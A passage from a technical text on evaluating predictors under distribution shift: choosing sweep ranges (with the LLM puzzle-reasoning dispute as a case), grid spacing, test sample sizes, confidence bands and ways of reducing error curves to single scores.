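A dispute over language models shows what happens when a sweep passes that point. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning on four puzzles, gradually increasing the puzzle size. They analysed 25 answers per size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and the team concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills. These experiments have no chosen source environments, because nobody outside the developers knows exactly what the models were trained on, but the choice of endpoints raises the same problem.

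In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another pair's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original tests included such sizes and counted every answer at those sizes as a failure.

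Like the questions with impossible premises discussed earlier, impossible sizes cause scores to drop for reasons unrelated to the predictor. They also shrink the differences between models' average scores. If two models score 90% and 60% on four solvable sizes, adding four impossible sizes on which both score 0% reduces their averages to 45% and 30%.

The second objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. In a few trials, models that had failed to list long solutions wrote a correct program for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens. The two results are consistent because a model can know the method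 well enough to program it and still make a mistake when listing the moves.

The limit does not explain why most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen suggests that these models chose to cut long answers short. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. They also dropped Hanoi sizes above 12 disks and limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They kept their main conclusion because most models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

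In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each setting ten times. On Hanoi, they removed the pressure on output length by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still failed from about eight disks upward. On River Crossing, they used only solvable settings. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

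With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, all of the same kind. With a boat for three, five pairs is the largest solvable number, and it leaves very few valid routes. The number of pairs is therefore a poor severity scale unless the boat's capacity stays fixed, and at a capacity of three the scale has to end at five.

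Both sides were partly right. The impossible sizes could not measure reasoning and had to be removed. But the failures on Hanoi started well inside the solvable range, and they continued when the models were asked for fewer moves at a time. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only Hanoi because every size has a solution, and found no truncated answers.

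Other puzzles need their own checks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles, including one in which the solver must measure an exact amount of water using two jugs. This puzzle is solvable when the target is no larger than the bigger jug and is a multiple of the jugs' greatest common divisor. Jugs of 3 and 5 litres can measure 4 litres, but jugs of 6 and 9 litres cannot, so the puzzle can switch back and forth between solvable and impossible as the jugs get larger. A single upper limit on jug size would therefore not be enough, and each combination of jugs and target has to pass the check separately.

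### Endpoints go out of date

A range that captures one model's collapse can be far too short for later models. On a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides, the models in the 2025 study collapsed at around four checkers per colour, which takes 24 moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had GPT-5.2 produce the moves in separate steps and, where its answers disagreed, look eight moves ahead and vote. The model solved the puzzle in all 50 runs at each size from 13 to 16 checkers per colour, and in 80% of runs at 17, which takes 323 moves.

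Part of this gain comes from the procedure, since the prompt also contained the solution strategy. The older model o4-mini failed beyond 11 checkers per colour when it handled each step in isolation, and beyond 13 when it looked ahead. On Hanoi, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the work among many separate model calls and solves the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. Single answers had failed at about eight disks.

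Utsho and colleagues still found that the performance of newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, fell sharply on their puzzles. Together, these results suggest that the point of collapse depends on the model and the procedure rather than on the puzzle. A benchmark can allow for this by generating puzzles of new sizes on demand instead of setting a maximum size.

### Spacing the points

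Even spacing is a reasonable default if equal steps in the parameter produce roughly equal shifts. Kuang and colleagues' bias rate r does not meet this condition, so it is better to space the grid evenly in correlation and calculate the value of r that produces each correlation. In the simplified case described earlier, correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to r ≈ 1.10, 1.24 and 1.55.

Logarithmic spacing multiplies the parameter by a constant factor at each step. It suits quantities whose ratios matter or whose sensitive region may lie close to zero. For noise, the seven values 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cover almost the same range as the ten even levels, and three of them fall in the gap where the CLIP network collapsed. A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so the sweep has to include the unshifted environment as a separate point. Li and colleagues used this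 kind of spacing for image resolution, which they reduced by a fifth at each level, from 256 pixels to 205, 164 and so on.

The choice of axis also affects how sudden a fall looks. Suppose a model gets each Hanoi move right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It then solves the n-disk puzzle with probability 0.99 raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
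| 4 | 15 | 86% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The imaginary model's accuracy seems to collapse between five and eight disks when plotted against the number of disks. It declines smoothly when plotted against the number of moves, because each extra move reduces the remaining chance of success by 1%. Utsho and colleagues define the collapse point as where accuracy falls most steeply, and treat an abrupt fall as a sign of shallow pattern matching. But this model is equally reliable on each move at every puzzle size, and its curve still has a steepest point between six and seven disks. An abrupt fall is informative only if it is sharper than the growth in solution length would produce.

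A real model's success rate does not always decline this evenly. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's errors on the checkers puzzle were concentrated on a few difficult moves. With their look-ahead method, o4-mini succeeded in 100%, 56% and 76% of runs at sizes 11, 12 and 13. A grid of odd sizes would show a mild decline from 100% to 76% and miss the dip at size 12. That dip is a little over two standard errors deep, so it may be real. A grid is certain to hit a dip only if its step is no wider than the dip.

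Locating a fall or a crossing takes fewer tests if the grid starts coarse and points are added where they are needed. Suppose two curves cross between noise levels of 0.32 and 0.40. Testing the midpoint shows which half contains the crossing, and two more halvings narrow it down to an interval of 0.01. With the original 11 environments, this takes 14 tests, while an even grid in steps of 0.01 up to 0.8 would take 81. Because the coarse grid has to reveal the crossing first, this method misses two crossings within the same step. Sampling noise can also lead to the wrong half being chosen, especially close to the crossing, where the two predictors differ least.

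Adding points in one region changes any simple average over the grid. On the grid θ = −1, 0, 1 and 2, the pooled predictor's average risk is 1.36, worse than 1 for X₁. Adding 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 lowers the pooled predictor's average to 0.92, which is better than X₁'s, although neither the range nor the predictors have changed. One remedy is to connect neighbouring points with straight lines and average the height of the resulting curve over the range. This gives 1.24 on the larger grid, close to the exact average of 1.20.

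### Stating the range

A report on a sweep should give both endpoints in the parameter's own units, the positions of the sources, and the reason the sweep stops where it does. It should make clear whether the experimenter chose the range before seeing the results or extended it afterwards, since an experimenter who keeps extending the range can often make a favoured method win. If some inputs lose their correct answer as the shift grows, the report should also explain how the experimenter checked for this and how many inputs they removed at each level.

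The report should also state where the ranking changes, or that it does not change within the range. For the running example, it could read: "We trained at θ = 1 and θ = 2 and tested from −2 to 2 in steps of 1. We fixed this range in advance and included negative slopes because installers sometimes reverse the gauge. The pooled predictor had the lower risk at 1 and 2, and the invariant predictor had the lower risk at −2, −1 and 0. We did not test slopes above 2."

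## How many test samples each environment needs

A report on a parameter sweep also has to give the number of test samples at each grid value, because any point on the estimated curve can be too high or too low by chance. Repeating the sweep with new test samples would give slightly different averages. New training data or a new random seed would give a different predictor, and if the grid values were drawn at random, the environments would change too. Using more test samples reduces only the variation that comes from which test samples were drawn.

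### The standard error at one grid value

If a classifier's true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n independent items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, this is 4 percentage points with 100 items and 0.4 points with 10,000.

For squared error, if the residuals are normal with mean zero, as in the running example, a squared residual has variance 2R², where R is the risk. The risk estimated from n samples then has a standard error of R√(2/n), which is 14% of the risk when n = 100. For the pooled predictor 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂, that standard error is 0.76 at θ = −2 but only 0.03 at θ = 2. For other losses, Miller (2024) recommends estimating the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the individual scores by √n (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

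These formulas require independent items. Ten noisy copies of one photograph provide less information than ten different photographs, and unequal weights also reduce the effective number of items. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

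The normal approximation also fails in very small samples. If a classifier gets all 20 items right, the estimated standard error of its accuracy is zero, yet a classifier with a true accuracy of 86% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. In simulations of small patient groups, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that intervals built from an estimate and its standard error contained the true value too rarely.

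### When a flat curve looks unstable

The invariant predictor X₁ has a risk of 1 in every environment. If we test it in 21 environments with 100 fresh samples in each, each risk estimate has a standard error of 0.141. The largest of 21 independent normal values is on average 1.89 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected maximum estimate is 1 + 1.89 × 0.141 ≈ 1.27. The exact figure is slightly higher, about 1.29, because squared errors are skewed. With 10,000 samples per environment, the expected maximum falls to 1.03.

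The lowest estimate is typically around 0.73, so the curve seems to range from 0.73 to 1.27 even though the true curve is flat. The standard deviation across environments, which Kuang and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a measure of instability, would be about 0.14 instead of zero.

This bias can reverse a ranking. On a grid of 21 slopes from 0.4 to 3.6, the pooled predictor's true maximum risk is 1.06, which is higher than that of X₁. With 100 fresh samples per slope, however, the estimated maximum averages about 1.16 for the pooled predictor and about 1.27 for X₁. This happens because the pooled predictor has high risk only near the two ends of the grid, whereas X₁ is equally likely to produce a high estimate at any of the 21 slopes.

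The same problem arises when researchers look for the patients most at risk. *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022) explains that the largest of several estimates overstates the largest true effect even if each estimate is unbiased. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that this bias is greatest when samples are small and the options are nearly tied, and all environments are tied when the error curve is flat.

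One remedy is to split the test data, using one half to find the worst environment and the other half to estimate the risk there. For X₁, the estimate then has an expected value of exactly 1, but its standard error rises to 0.2 because it uses only 50 samples. Splitting can also understate the true maximum, since the environment that looks worst in the first half may not be the worst one.

### Testing both predictors on the same samples

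Most sweeps compare predictors, so the precision of the difference matters more than that of either curve. If both predictors face the same samples, a hard sample tends to raise both losses, and part of the noise cancels. The variance of the difference in losses is

Var(loss A) + Var(loss B) − 2 Cov(loss A, loss B).

With separate test sets, the covariance term is zero.

At θ = 0.5, the pooled predictor has a risk of 0.96 and X₁ has a risk of 1. Their errors are 0.4X₁ + 0.8ε_Y − 0.4ε₂ and ε_Y, respectively, with a covariance of 0.8. For normal variables with mean zero, the covariance of the squares is twice the square of the variables' covariance, which is 1.28 here. The two losses have variances of 1.84 and 2, so the variance of their difference is 3.84 if each predictor is tested on separate samples and 3.84 − 2.56 = 1.28 if both are tested on the same samples. For the true difference of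 0.04 to equal two standard errors, we need about 9,600 separate samples for each predictor, or about 3,200 shared samples.

The same calculation at other slopes gives the following approximate numbers.

| θ | Pooled risk minus invariant risk | Samples per predictor, separate | Samples, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.12 | 19 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 98 | 39 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 1 | −0.44 | 54 | 25 |
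| 2 | −0.76 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | −0.44 | 54 | 51 |

Testing both predictors on the same samples helps little at θ = 2 and θ = 3, where their squared errors are only weakly correlated, but it rarely hurts and it halves the number of samples to generate. A few dozen samples are enough to tell which predictor is better far from a crossing, but thousands may not be enough near one.

If the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the estimated difference will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. To detect the difference at θ = 0.5 four times out of five, we would need about 6,300 shared samples.

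When two classifiers are tested on the same items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. Suppose their accuracies are 80% and 78%, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items. The two-point gap then equals two standard errors with about 1,000 shared items. With separate test sets, each classifier would need about 3,300 items.

Language models add another source of noise, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the noise due to the choice of questions. Repeated runs on one set of questions show only how much a model's answers vary, so they can make a result look more certain than it is. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models with accuracies near 50% have to differ by about 11 points for significance at the 5% level if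 the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Reusing random draws along the grid

An experimenter can also reuse the same random draws at every grid value. In the running example, the experimenter draws ε₁, ε_Y and ε₂ once and calculates X₂ from them at each θ. The error of X₁ is then the same ε_Y in every environment, so its estimated curve is exactly flat. The height of the curve still has a standard error of 0.14 with 100 samples, but the false instability disappears and the expected maximum is 1.

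The pooled predictor's risk falls by 0.56 between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5. With 100 fresh samples at each slope, the estimate of that fall has a standard error of 0.25. Reusing the same draws at each slope reduces the standard error to 0.08.

The disadvantage is that errors along the curve are correlated. The pooled predictor's estimated risks at those two slopes have a correlation of 0.99, so one unlucky draw shifts that whole stretch of the curve, and the curve can be smooth without being precise. Averaging the estimated risk of X₁ over 21 environments reduces the standard error to 0.03 if each environment has fresh samples, but leaves it at 0.14 if they all share the same 100.

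Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, note that it works well in many models, although it provably helps in only a limited class of systems. However, it can make a fitted curve less accurate. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) advises against it when the goal is to predict a simulator's output rather than find the best setting. Zou and Zhang (2018), in *Stochastic Kriging for Inadequate Simulation Models*, found that it can help or hurt when the fit also uses real data.

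Sweeps that alter images usually reuse the same draws across environments automatically. Li and colleagues, for example, made every noise level from the same 10,000 digit images. Reusing the seed in a robot simulator may help less. If the robot falls over sooner in one environment, later random numbers can control different events, which makes the results less correlated.

### More grid points or more samples per point

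When the total number of samples is fixed, each extra grid point leaves fewer for the others. How much this matters depends on what the experimenter wants to estimate. The table shows three ways of allocating 2,100 fresh samples to X₁, using the normal approximation for the maximum.

| Grid points | Samples per point | Standard error of the average risk | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 420 | 0.03 | 1.08 |
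| 21 | 100 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 21 | 0.03 | 1.77 |

A finer grid does not make the average over the range less precise, but it does make the raw maximum less reliable. With only 21 samples per point, the true figure is even higher than 1.77.

A coarse grid adds its own error because a plot joins the points with straight lines, while the curve may bend between them. *A Grid-Rate Condition for Valid Uniform Inference* (Tsyawo, 2026) uses a standard bound for smooth curves, which says that the gap between curve and line is at most Mh²/8, where h is the spacing and M is the largest absolute second derivative. The pooled predictor's risk has a second derivative of 0.64 everywhere, so with a spacing of 1 the gap is 0.08 halfway between points. Around θ = 0, the standard error is 0.21 with 100 samples and 0.02 with 10,000. Adding grid points would therefore improve the plotted curve only slightly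 with 100 samples, but with 10,000 the spacing causes most of the error.

Tsyawo shows that the number of grid points should grow faster than the fourth root of the sample size. If the number of samples rises a hundredfold, the grid needs somewhat more than three times as many points. The theorem covers smooth curves whose estimates vary together along the grid, so it fits a sweep that reuses the same test items at every point better than one that draws fresh samples. If the curve has sharp corners, the number of points should grow faster than the square root of the sample size. No such rule works for a curve with a sudden jump, because a straight line between the points on either side of the jump stays wrong however close they are.

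Fitting a curve combines information from neighbouring points. If we fit a parabola to the 21 estimates for X₁, the standard error falls from 0.14 to 0.05 in the middle of the range, as if each point had about nine times as many samples. It falls only to 0.08 at the ends. The fit is safe here because we know the true curve is a parabola or a flat line, but we usually don't know the shape of the curve for an image classifier.

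Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90% up to one grid point and 50% from the next onward. If we replace each value with the average of the five points centred on it, the curve becomes 90, 82, 74, 66, 58 and 50%, so a drop of 40 points in one step looks like a steady decline over five. Plotting the original estimates next to the smoothed curve shows the distortion. At the last point before the drop, the estimate is 90% and the smoothed value is 74%. With 400 test samples, the standard error of the original estimate is 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain the 16-point gap.

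Stochastic kriging fits a curve more flexibly, estimating from the data how quickly the curve varies and giving noisier points less weight. It too can blur an abrupt fall if it assumes the same smoothness everywhere. Wang and Haaland (2017), in *Controlling Sources of Inaccuracy in Stochastic Kriging*, recommend placing more points where the curve changes most.

Test samples can also be allocated in stages. *Replication or exploration?* (Binois, Huang and colleagues, 2017) presents a rule for choosing, after each run, whether to repeat an existing setting or try a new one. In an illustration from *Gearing Gaussian process modeling and sequential design towards stochastic simulators* (2024), a similar rule spread 900 runs over about 120 settings when the goal was to estimate the whole curve accurately. When the goal was to find where the curve crossed 0.5, the method concentrated repeated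 runs on both sides of the crossing. A sweep designed to find where one predictor overtakes another should likewise concentrate repeated runs on both sides of that point.

### Confidence bands for the whole curve

When each point on the curve has its own 95% interval, the chance that all the intervals contain the true risk can be well below 95%. With 21 independent intervals, it is 0.95²¹, or 34%. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) gives an example with eight points, in which the intervals covered the whole curve 63–68% of the time.

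A simultaneous band replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted 5% error equally among the points, which gives a multiplier of 3.04 for 21 points. For X₁ with 100 samples per environment, the band extends about 0.43 on either side of the estimate instead of 0.28. If the estimates are independent, we can also find the multiplier by simulating 21 standard normal values many times and recording the largest absolute value each time, which gives almost the same result, 3.03. *Efficient estimation of subgroup treatment effects using multi-source data* (2024) uses this approach.

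When a sweep reuses its test items, the estimates are correlated, so a narrower band is enough. The sup-t method finds the multiplier that sets the band's width.

1. Draw a new test set from the original items with replacement, keeping each item's losses at all grid values together.
2. Recalculate the curve. At each grid value, divide the change from the original estimate by its standard error.
3. Record the largest of these ratios in absolute value.
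4. Repeat this many times and take the value that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below.

Zivich, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons*, compared the Bonferroni and sup-t methods on a curve showing how the effect of an HIV treatment varied with patients' initial immune cell counts. On the same data, the Bonferroni multiplier rose from 3.29 with 50 grid points to 4.06 with 1,000. The sup-t multiplier stayed at about 2.80, because estimates at nearby points have nearly the same error.

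Neither band is guaranteed to cover a dip between grid points. In Tsyawo's simulations, bands on fixed grids performed reasonably for flat or very smooth curves but could miss the true curve too often when it bent between the points.

For comparing two predictors, the most useful band is one around the difference between their curves, which shows where the ranking is clear and where it is uncertain. Claiming that one predictor wins somewhere on the grid requires the wider multiplier, because 21 comparisons give 21 chances of a false win. The wider multiplier is unnecessary for claiming that it wins at every grid value, since all 21 comparisons have to succeed.

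### Retraining and the choice of environments

All these calculations treat the predictor as fixed. If we repeatedly fitted the pooled predictor to new training data, with 100 samples from each source, its true risk at θ = −2 would vary between fits with a standard deviation of about 0.41, by the usual large-sample approximation. Testing one of these fitted predictors on 10,000 samples measures its risk to within about 0.08, but does not measure the variation between fits.

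When evaluating a training method, it is better to divide the same total number of test samples among several training runs. One run with 10,000 test samples estimates the method's average risk at θ = −2 with a standard error of 0.42. Ten runs with 1,000 fresh test samples each reduce the standard error to 0.15. Adding grid values cannot replace retraining, because each training run shifts many points of the curve together.

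Zhao and colleagues used 12 policies and 20 runs per policy, but the 240 results are not independent because runs of the same policy share whatever that policy learned. When the walking robot's observations were noisy, policies trained without noise had an average return of 2,522 (reported spread 593), and those trained with noise had an average of 3,036 (reported spread 576). If the spreads are standard deviations across the 12 policies, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors. Testing each policy 200 times instead of 20 would not remove the variation between policies.

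Kuang and colleagues used more datasets in their 2020 study, with 50 training sets and 50 test sets at each bias rate. The repetition matters because their method's error varied little across environments, with a standard deviation of 0.012 around an average of 0.473. If each test set had 2,000 samples, like the training sets, using only one would add noise of about 0.007 to the error measured in each environment, more than half of that standard deviation. Averaging over 50 reduces the noise to about 0.001.

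The choice of environments adds variation only if the conclusion is meant to extend beyond them. A fixed, evenly spaced grid is not a random sample, so a curve at those values needs no correction. But if an experimenter draws 21 slopes at random between −2 and 2 to estimate the pooled predictor's average risk over that range, the random choice of slopes alone gives the average a standard error of 0.33. Testing more samples at each slope does not reduce this error.

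This limit is hard to avoid with natural domains because there are so few of them. Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, trained networks 384 times, covering six training conditions, four image datasets, four held-out domains per dataset and four seeds. They averaged over the seeds first rather than counting them as extra domains. The specialised method was 1.61 percentage points less accurate than pooled training on average, and worse on all four datasets. Their main test calculates how often a result this extreme would occur if each dataset were equally likely to favour either method. Four datasets allow 16 possible patterns of wins, and one method wins on all four datasets in only two of them, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/16 = 0.125, however many images or seeds are used.

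| Sweep or benchmark | Training runs per setting | Test data per environment |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, simulated robots | 12 seeds | 20 runs per policy |
| Kuang and colleagues, bias rates | 50 training sets | 50 datasets |
| Li and colleagues, noisy digits | 20, with different settings | 10,000 images |
| Gupta and Sethi, natural images | 4 seeds | images from one domain |

### Many environments with few labels

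In a synthetic sweep, more test samples usually take only more computing time. Real environments may need human graders or expensive model runs, which leaves only a few labelled items in each. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) studied this problem in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 labelled questions per type, and could check every estimate because they already had the answers to all 9,324 questions.

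Their method first adjusts each group's accuracy using information available for every question, such as the share of earlier models that answered it correctly. If a group's sample happens to contain unusually hard questions, the adjustment raises its estimate. The method then combines the adjusted estimate with a prediction from a model fitted to all the groups. The group's own estimate gets the weight

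σ²/(σ² + d),

where d is the variance of that estimate and σ² is the variance of the true group accuracies around the model's predictions. A group with few labels therefore moves further towards the prediction.

The plain group averages had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Pulling them towards a common average, without any other information, barely helped. Using the questions' past difficulty and the grouping of task types into five benchmarks reduced the error to 5.9 points, about the reduction expected from doubling the number of labels. But when Kawano and colleagues treated a weaker model's right and wrong answers as direct predictions, without estimating how much to rely on them, the error rose to more than 10 points.

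In a sweep, the shift parameter itself could help predict each environment's risk, and older predictors could show which test items are hard. But the weighting also pulls the risk estimate for a truly bad environment towards those of the others, most strongly where labels are scarce. An environment that looks much worse than its neighbours on 27 items needs more labels before anyone smooths its estimate.

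## Reducing a curve to a single score

Ranking many predictors usually means reducing each error curve to one number, and the ranking can depend on how this is done. In the running example, with θ spread evenly from 0 to 2, the pooled predictor 0.4X₁ + 0.4X₂ has the lower average risk (0.67 against 1 for X₁), while X₁ has the lower worst-case risk (1 against 1.52). These are exact risks, so the two rankings would still differ with more test data.

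The table adds a third predictor, which ignores its inputs and always predicts 0. Its risk is 2 at every θ.

| Score for θ from 0 to 2 | Pooled | X₁ | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Area under the risk curve | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| Stability error | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case risk | 1.52 | 1 | 2 |
| Median risk | 0.56 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9-quantile of risk | 1.28 | 1 | 2 |
| Average risk relative to "always 0" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |

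### Averages and areas

The average error is the mean of the risks at the grid values. It equals the expected risk in an environment drawn at random from the grid, so it suits a user who will face many environments, spread evenly over the grid, and can offset a bad one with several good ones.

Which predictor has the lower average risk can depend on how often each value of θ occurs. The pooled predictor has the lower average risk as long as the mean squared distance of θ from 2 is under 2.375. Suppose that some gauges work, with θ = 2, and the rest have stopped responding, with θ = 0. X₁ then has the lower average risk once more than 59% of the gauges have stopped. A simple average over a grid treats every grid value as equally likely, even if the experimenter doesn't believe they are.

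*LIBERO-MOR* weights every type of perturbation equally and describes its overall score as a summary of one specified test mixture. A robot that often has communication delays would need different weights from one that mostly works in poor visual conditions.

For their simulated robots, Zhao and colleagues used the area under the curve, which adds up the return at each shift strength multiplied by the step between strengths. They chose it because the strength of the shift at test time may be unknown. With equal steps, the area is the average multiplied by a constant, so both rank policies in the same order. The area also gives equal weight to equal intervals on whatever scale the experimenter picked. Four of the seven logarithmically spaced noise levels suggested earlier are at or below 0.08, but only one of the ten evenly spaced levels is, so a simple average would give mild noise much more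 weight on the logarithmic grid.

The area also grows with the range of the sweep, so areas from sweeps with different ranges are not comparable. The formula counts a full step for each endpoint, which inflates the result on a coarse grid. With five values of θ from 0 to 2, it gives 1.80 for the pooled predictor instead of 1.33.

### Spread across environments

Kuang and colleagues defined the stability error in 2018 as the standard deviation of the error across environments:

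√( Σ (error in e − average error)² / (m − 1) ),

where m is the number of environments. It measures how evenly a predictor performs, which matters if, for example, a hospital group wants every site to get similar service.

The stability error alone does not distinguish X₁ from the predictor that always outputs 0, since both score a perfect zero. It can also penalise a predictor for unusually low errors, because these raise the standard deviation just as unusually high ones do. For θ between 0.5 and 3.5, the pooled predictor has a lower risk than X₁ everywhere, yet its stability error is 0.21.

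Kuang and colleagues avoid the first problem by also using the average error, and *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two scores. Two scores do not always give a ranking, though. The pooled predictor has the better average error between 0 and 2, and X₁ has the better stability error. If a user multiplies the stability error by some factor and adds it to the average error, X₁ has the lower total when the factor is above about 0.87, but the definitions do not specify a factor.

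### Worst cases and quantiles

The worst-case error is the largest risk on the grid. It is the natural choice when a single bad environment would be intolerable, or when an opponent can choose the environment. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) ranks models by their largest degradation over a set of simulated faults, because a low mean can hide one severe failure. Two models' scores may come from different faults.

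In a sweep that moves in one direction away from the sources, the worst case is usually the last point. In the running example, a linear predictor's worst case is always at one end of the range, because its risk curve is a parabola that opens upwards. The score therefore depends heavily on where the experimenter ends the sweep. If the lower end of the range is θ = 0.5 instead of 0, the pooled predictor's worst-case risk drops from 1.52 to 0.96, and it beats X₁ on this score too.

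Stronger image corruptions don't always do more damage. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, glass blur did the most damage at its mildest level and the least at its strongest, averaged over nine models. Testing only the strongest level would have missed the worst case.

Estimated maxima also tend to be too high, as the previous section explained. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) calls worst-location accuracy extremely brittle when some locations have only a few images.

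Quantiles can score a predictor on cases between the typical and the worst. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) assume that environments come from a probability distribution. The α-quantile of a predictor's risk is the smallest number t such that the risk is at most t with probability at least α. Setting α = 0.5 gives the median, and α = 1 gives the worst case, ignoring environments of probability zero.

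For θ uniform between 0 and 2, the pooled predictor's α-quantile is 0.24 + 1.28α², which is below 1 for α up to 0.77 and above 1 beyond that. A user who wants a bound that holds in three out of four environments should therefore choose the pooled predictor, and one who wants it to hold in nine out of ten should choose X₁. Stating the disagreement in terms of α seems more useful than "average against worst case", because α has a meaning that a user can discuss.

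Eastwood and colleagues also built a training method that minimises a chosen quantile, and used real data to compare it with pooled training. One of the datasets divides molecules into 43,793 test environments.

| Training method | Mean risk | 0.99-quantile | Worst risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.051 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

Pooled training has a slightly lower mean risk, but the quantile method has a much lower worst-case risk. Their 0.99-quantiles are close, so the large worst-case gap comes from the worst 1% of environments, about 440 of them. An environment contains 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst-case risk may depend on a few molecules.

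Quantiles need many environments. Eastwood and colleagues did not compare them on standard benchmarks with four or six environments, where a 0.9-quantile would mean little. On a grid, a quantile has the same hidden weighting as an average. It also does not depend on how large the risks above it are. If the risk in the worst 5% of environments rose from 2 to 200, the 0.9-quantile would not change. The superquantile, which averages the risks beyond the quantile, would increase. For the pooled predictor at α = 0.9, the superquantile is about 1.40.

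### Scores relative to a reference model

Averaging over several kinds of shift raises another problem, since some kinds are simply harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, addressed it in ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. A classifier's corruption error for one corruption is

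(sum of its error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five).

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the 15 ratios of a network's error to that of AlexNet, an older image network used as the reference. The ratios are usually given as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100. A second version, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much the error rises under corruption.

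The two versions can give very different impressions of progress. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet, and its mCE is 76.7. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all images. The relative version can also mislead, because a classifier that guesses at random does no worse on corrupted images than on clean ones and so gets a perfect score.

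*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) contains a similar conflict between scores. It tests models that estimate one quantity, such as heart rate, from other sensors. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to cause errors, made one heart-rate model less accurate on clean data, but its accuracy fell more slowly as sensor faults grew. The adversarially trained version had a higher average error under faults than the original, but ranked second among all the models tested when error was measured relative to error on clean data.

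The choice of reference classifier can change a ranking, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do. Suppose classifier A has error rates of 20% and 60% under two corruptions, and B has 30% and 48%. If the reference's error rates are 40% and 80%, A's mean ratio to the reference is 0.625 and B's is 0.675, so A ranks first. If the reference's error rates are 80% and 60%, A's mean ratio is still 0.625 but B's falls to about 0.59, so B ranks first.

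The choice of reference doesn't affect a comparison of two classifiers by the geometric mean of their ratios, because the reference cancels. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how objects will move, uses a geometric mean for part of its score to penalise uneven performance. It then takes ordinary averages over metrics and benchmarks, so the choice of reference can matter again.

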